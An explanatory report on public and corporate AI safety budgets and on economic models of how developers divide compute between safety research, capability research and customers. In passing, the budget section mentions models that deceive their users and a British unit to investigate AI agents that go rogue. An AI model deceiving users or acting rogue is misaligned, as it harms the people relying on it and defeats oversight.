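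CAISI's influence and visibility shrank more than its work did. In November 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek with American models, which suited the new emphasis on competition. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a minor part in that summer's decisions to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models. None of these changes show in its budget, which stayed at $10 million. The ban on publishing makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the research has changed.

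Unlike the British institute, Safeguarded AI kept its name but changed its purpose, from gatekeepers for powerful AI to secure software and infrastructure. However, ARIA has moved the programme from the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which it shares with a programme on how AI agents can deal with each other securely. If ARIA's next accounts combine the two programmes, nobody outside the agency will be able to track the safety spending from year to year.

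### Safety budgets beside capability budgets

Britain's plans give the best comparison between public funding for AI safety and for AI capability. The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers for AI, and the Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies.

| | Plans before October 2026 | Added in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | £120 million |
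| AI Research Resource | £1 billion | No figure |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | £140 million |

Before October 2026 the institute had about 14% of the total for the three. The new money raises its share to 18%, so both the amount and the share of safety funding will have risen if the government delivers what it has announced. The £140 million figure comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because the sums may cover different periods and safety researchers can also use public computers.

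In the year from April 2026, before any of the extra money, the institute's planned budget fell by £6 million and its share of funding also fell. In its budget request to Parliament, DSIT (2026) sought an extra £150.3 million in one budget line, mainly for the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI. That increase was two and a half times the institute's entire budget. DSIT may have preferred to fund computers over testing, but there is no record of it moving money from one to the other.

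Greenberg reports that UK Research and Innovation, the country's largest public research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Adding this sum to the table could count some money twice, because the sum includes work that the funder carries out for DSIT. An unknown share of it may pay for safety research.

The label "AI security" makes the British safety budget look bigger than it is. TechUK counts more than £415 million under that heading in the October package, but only 29% of it is for the institute. The rest pays for defences against disease and cyberattacks, many of which use AI as a tool. These defences could save lives, including in attacks that use AI, but they will not help researchers understand why a model deceives its users. A separate £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue is closer to safety work, though the unit will mostly respond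 to incidents.

In the United States, CAISI's funding stayed flat while the government put new money into AI capability. The fiscal 2026 budget included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers and data. This was three times CAISI's $10 million allocation. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, even though total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times CAISI's allocation, though the ratio is only a rough guide because a pledge is not an allocation. Even the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for CAISI would take 50 years to total $5 billion. CAISI's share of federal AI spending has almost certainly shrunk.

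## Economic models of dividing resources between safety and capability

Budgets show how a company or government divided its resources, but not whether another division would have been better or whether competition would have prevented it. Economists and philosophers have built models to study both questions. The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how many developers are competing, how much time a developer saves by neglecting safety, and how much safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured that reduction for advanced AI, and assuming a different value can reverse a model's recommendation.

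### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

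Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier by ε. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

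*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

| Teams (*n*) | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so competition has halved safety in the top row. But adding a second team doesn't reduce safety if the two teams don't much mind losing to each other, or if ability usually decides the race. When μ is 2, two teams would gain too little from reducing safety to do it, but three teams would reduce it.

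Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 1. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. At a safety level of 0.3, the other team could overtake only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over every possible gap, the chance of disaster in the two-team example is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. This supports showing measurements of unreleased models to auditors but not to competitors.

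Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Real developers may not calculate the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which a safe move took them one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind helped explain their unsafe moves, along with their appetite for risk. Players in a game have far less to lose than a company, but the result suggests that even cautious developers may take risks when they fall behind.

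### Common rules and extra money

Suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.8 in the two-team example with a 50% risk. Both teams would prefer a lower level, so both choose exactly 0.8. Each still wins half the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Each team's expected value from the race rises from 0.25 to 0.4, so both have a reason to welcome the rule.

One team can also improve the outcome alone if its rival believes its promise to be safer. If it commits to a safety level of 0.8, the rival's best reply is to raise its own from 0.5 to about 0.69, because the rival now wins more often and has more to lose from a disaster. The chance of disaster falls to about 27%. The team that committed first wins only 39% of the time, but its expected value still rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

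Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that such commitments can help. Their model is closer to a real budget because each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that each firm gives a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Dividing the same total among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

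Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and a 60% chance of earning its builder 10. Building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If a rival builds it instead, a firm faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain, which is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. A firm that expects a rival to go ahead will therefore race, and may sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down.

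In this model, more money per firm always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, where firms expect to gain from AGI, and more dangerous if the number is above it. Excitement about AI could therefore help safety if it enriches a few existing companies, but harm it if it also attracts many new ones. To use this result, a government would have to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level, which depends on what companies expect to earn and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

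### Gan's model of one laboratory

Customers are missing from both race models, although serving them uses much of an AI company's compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes them. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers one laboratory that divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

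*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The model covers a "takeoff" period. Capability, *F*, starts at 0, when AI can fully automate coding, and ends at 1, when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. Total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. Progress follows this equation:

capability gained per month = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

The term φ(*F*) is the speed-up from using better models to do the research, and it grows tenfold during the takeoff. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the pace. A laboratory that halves its research share finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because compute keeps growing.

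Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*:

knowledge gained per month = σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)]

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory also learns by watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger in any month is:

danger = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × capability gained per month] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

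The term *h* is the risk from having a model of a given capability for another month, and *k* is the risk from each step to a stronger model. Slower progress increases the total risk from *h* but not from *k*. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. If the risks add up to *H* over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

### Who should give up the compute

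Suppose a regulator wants to move one more percentage point of compute to safety. Taking it from customers gives them less service during the takeoff but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research leaves customers' share unchanged but makes the takeoff end about three days later. Because the delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level, taking the compute from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the processors that become available when capability research ends.

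Gan therefore compares the danger removed for each unit of service that customers lose:

| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use all the compute freed at the end | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers could use the freed compute immediately, they would lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their share during the takeoff. Otherwise they would lose little, and the extra compute should come from capability research. The answer changes when customers could use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff. Gan assumes they get 45% during a full-speed takeoff.

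That threshold is sensitive to the assumed starting split of compute. If capability research had more than 64% of compute at the start, instead of the assumed 50%, it should be worthwhile however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that capability research had more than 64%. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

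The answer also depends on how much people value extra service. Gan assumes that doubling the value of service takes four times the compute. If it took sixteen times, the compute for safety research should come from capability research even if customers could use everything, because the loss to customers would grow quickly as more compute was taken from them. If the value of service rose almost in line with compute, the compute for safety research should come from customers in both cases.

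### Where the 51% comes from

For the main results, Gan caps customers' loss at 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during an 18-month takeoff. Capability research keeps its 50% share of compute, so capability advances are not delayed.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Catastrophe, if 75% at full speed | Catastrophe, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
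| Same extra amount throughout | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Most of the extra amount early | More than a third, falling to 5% halfway | 51% | 14% |

Early spending works better because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the 51% probability by less than one percentage point. With six times the budget for lost service, cuts to research matter much more, and the probability falls to 21% or lower.

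These percentages follow from assumed values and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered it "for the sake of example", along with an estimate that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and chooses σ to match. With that value, ordinary safety research halves all later danger about every eight months.

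The model is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because Gan assumed it was productive enough to work. If safety research were a quarter as productive, and the underlying danger stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe would be 98% at full speed and 97% with nearly three times the safety share. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it continued at full strength afterwards, the risk would be 99% even with the same extra safety compute.

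Gan measures the cost to customers with an index, not in money, so the model cannot be used to determine whether the safety is worth buying. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers that question for society as a whole. He estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's GDP per person. If spending removed that risk, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years. In most of the cases he models, at least 1% is justified even without counting future generations. In the United States, 1% would be roughly $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what donors give to AI safety. Jones's result also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

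### Minimum shares for safety

The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. In the race models, a company that slows down alone risks losing, so such a rule should cover every company. Setting both minimums also prevents a company from protecting its place in the race by taking all the compute for safety research from its customers.

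However, a fixed share can fail if safety work also advances capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25% for safety would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research. Each unit of safety compute would then do 0.2 units' worth of capability research, which is also the figure that Gan uses to test this problem. Putting the proposed shares into Gan's equations gives these results:

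| Capability research done by each unit of safety compute | Effective capability share | Length of takeoff | Delay compared with full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 33 months | 15 months |
| 0.2 units | 10% | 28 months | 10 months |
| 0.6 units | 20% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 1 unit | 30% | 22 months | 4 months |

The company follows the 25% rule in every row, but the delay in the last row is only about a quarter of the delay in the first. A company that wants to win will choose the safety projects that help its models most, and training from human feedback would once have been an excellent choice.

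The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, apart from approved exceptions. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company published its work, not decide what counts as safety. But published advances would still speed up the whole industry, including companies in China. Publication could also make the safety research less useful, since a company might keep its best secret methods out of the experiments. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it only if the rule improves safety.

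Gan's results suggest that regulators should study whether safety work also advances capability before they set a final share for safety. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, choosing one without knowing how productive safety research is raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the baseline budget. Not knowing whether safety work advances capability raised it by up to 5.9 points. In Gan's model, the loss is a missed opportunity, because capability progress from safety work benefits customers and the regulator could have required more safety.

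The AI Futures Project and Gan also disagree about timing, which is harder to resolve. The AI Futures Project objects that giving safety a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time early in the takeoff. It would rather go slowly near the end, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research. Gan recommends putting the most compute into safety early, and making most of any cuts to capability research then too. Much of the difference comes from Gan's baseline assumption that better models make capability research ten times as productive but do nothing for safety research. Safety's share could rise relative to customers' share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive during the takeoff. AI agents already do much of the research at leading companies, so a threefold gain is plausible, and Gan's advice to favour safety early is less secure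 than the result suggests.

### Spending the time gained on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow capability progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes an extra year or two, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He heads a leading AI company, so he would also benefit if rivals had to slow down with him. The race models show that he could want this and still be right about the danger.

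In Gan's model, the value of delay depends on what safety researchers learn during it. If they learned nothing, slower progress would only prolong the time spent with dangerous models. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as the model assumes, slowing capability research on its own increases the danger. Above that level, slowing down helps even if safety's share of compute stays the same, because safety knowledge has longer to build up.

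Compute keeps growing during a slowdown. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that a laboratory that pauses therefore has more compute when it reaches each later level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also by Gan, explains that the laboratory can make up some of the lost time because, after a late start, a small share of the larger total is enough to keep to the usual schedule, and the rest can go to safety. But the same growth would let an impatient company rush through the most dangerous levels after the pause.

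One or two years may also be too short. Gan models a pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at 5% of a constant amount of compute. Gan chose σ so that the chance of catastrophe is 40% after a one-year pause, and the formula then gives about 18% after two years and 5% after four. These numbers support Lifland's (2026) argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. He therefore thinks that a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

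### How readily researchers change subject

All of these models let a developer move resources to safety immediately. Processors can move within a week, as OpenAI showed in 2026, but people may take longer. The best measurements of how researchers change subjects come from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for particular subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Each call for applications set aside about $2 million to $3 million.

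In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This separates the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

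He also estimated the cost of attracting scientists to a new subject. For each funding call, he looked at the money on offer, how similar the subject was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. He inferred the cost of changing direction from how much money scientists passed up to stay with familiar work. He estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in their research, more than any common NIH grant provides. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a fairly small change would require an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding.

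Scientists deciding whether to apply for a targeted grant gave much more weight to its similarity to their earlier work than to money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted grants can still be worthwhile, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost.

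Unsteady funding can also disrupt research. Tham (2020) examined laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. Over the two years around the delay, they cut monthly spending by more than 20% on average and by more than 90% in the worst month, mostly by spending less on employees. If funding for AI safety rises and falls with excitement about AI, safety research could likewise lose trained people who are hard to replace quickly when funding returns.

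Myers's dollar figures probably do not apply to AI. Biomedical professors spend many years specialising and mostly choose their own subjects, whereas an AI company can reassign its engineers, and safety and capability research need similar skills. The engineers at Stanford Research Institute switched from neural networks to symbolic AI in about two years. AI agents may make switching even easier. But $4 million would tempt an AI researcher less if they already own valuable shares in a company.

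The finding about similarity is more likely to hold, and it makes minimum safety shares harder to design. Capability researchers can most easily take up the safety projects closest to their present work, but these are also the most likely to advance capability. Paying people to retrain in less familiar subjects would help. Myers notes that he knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.
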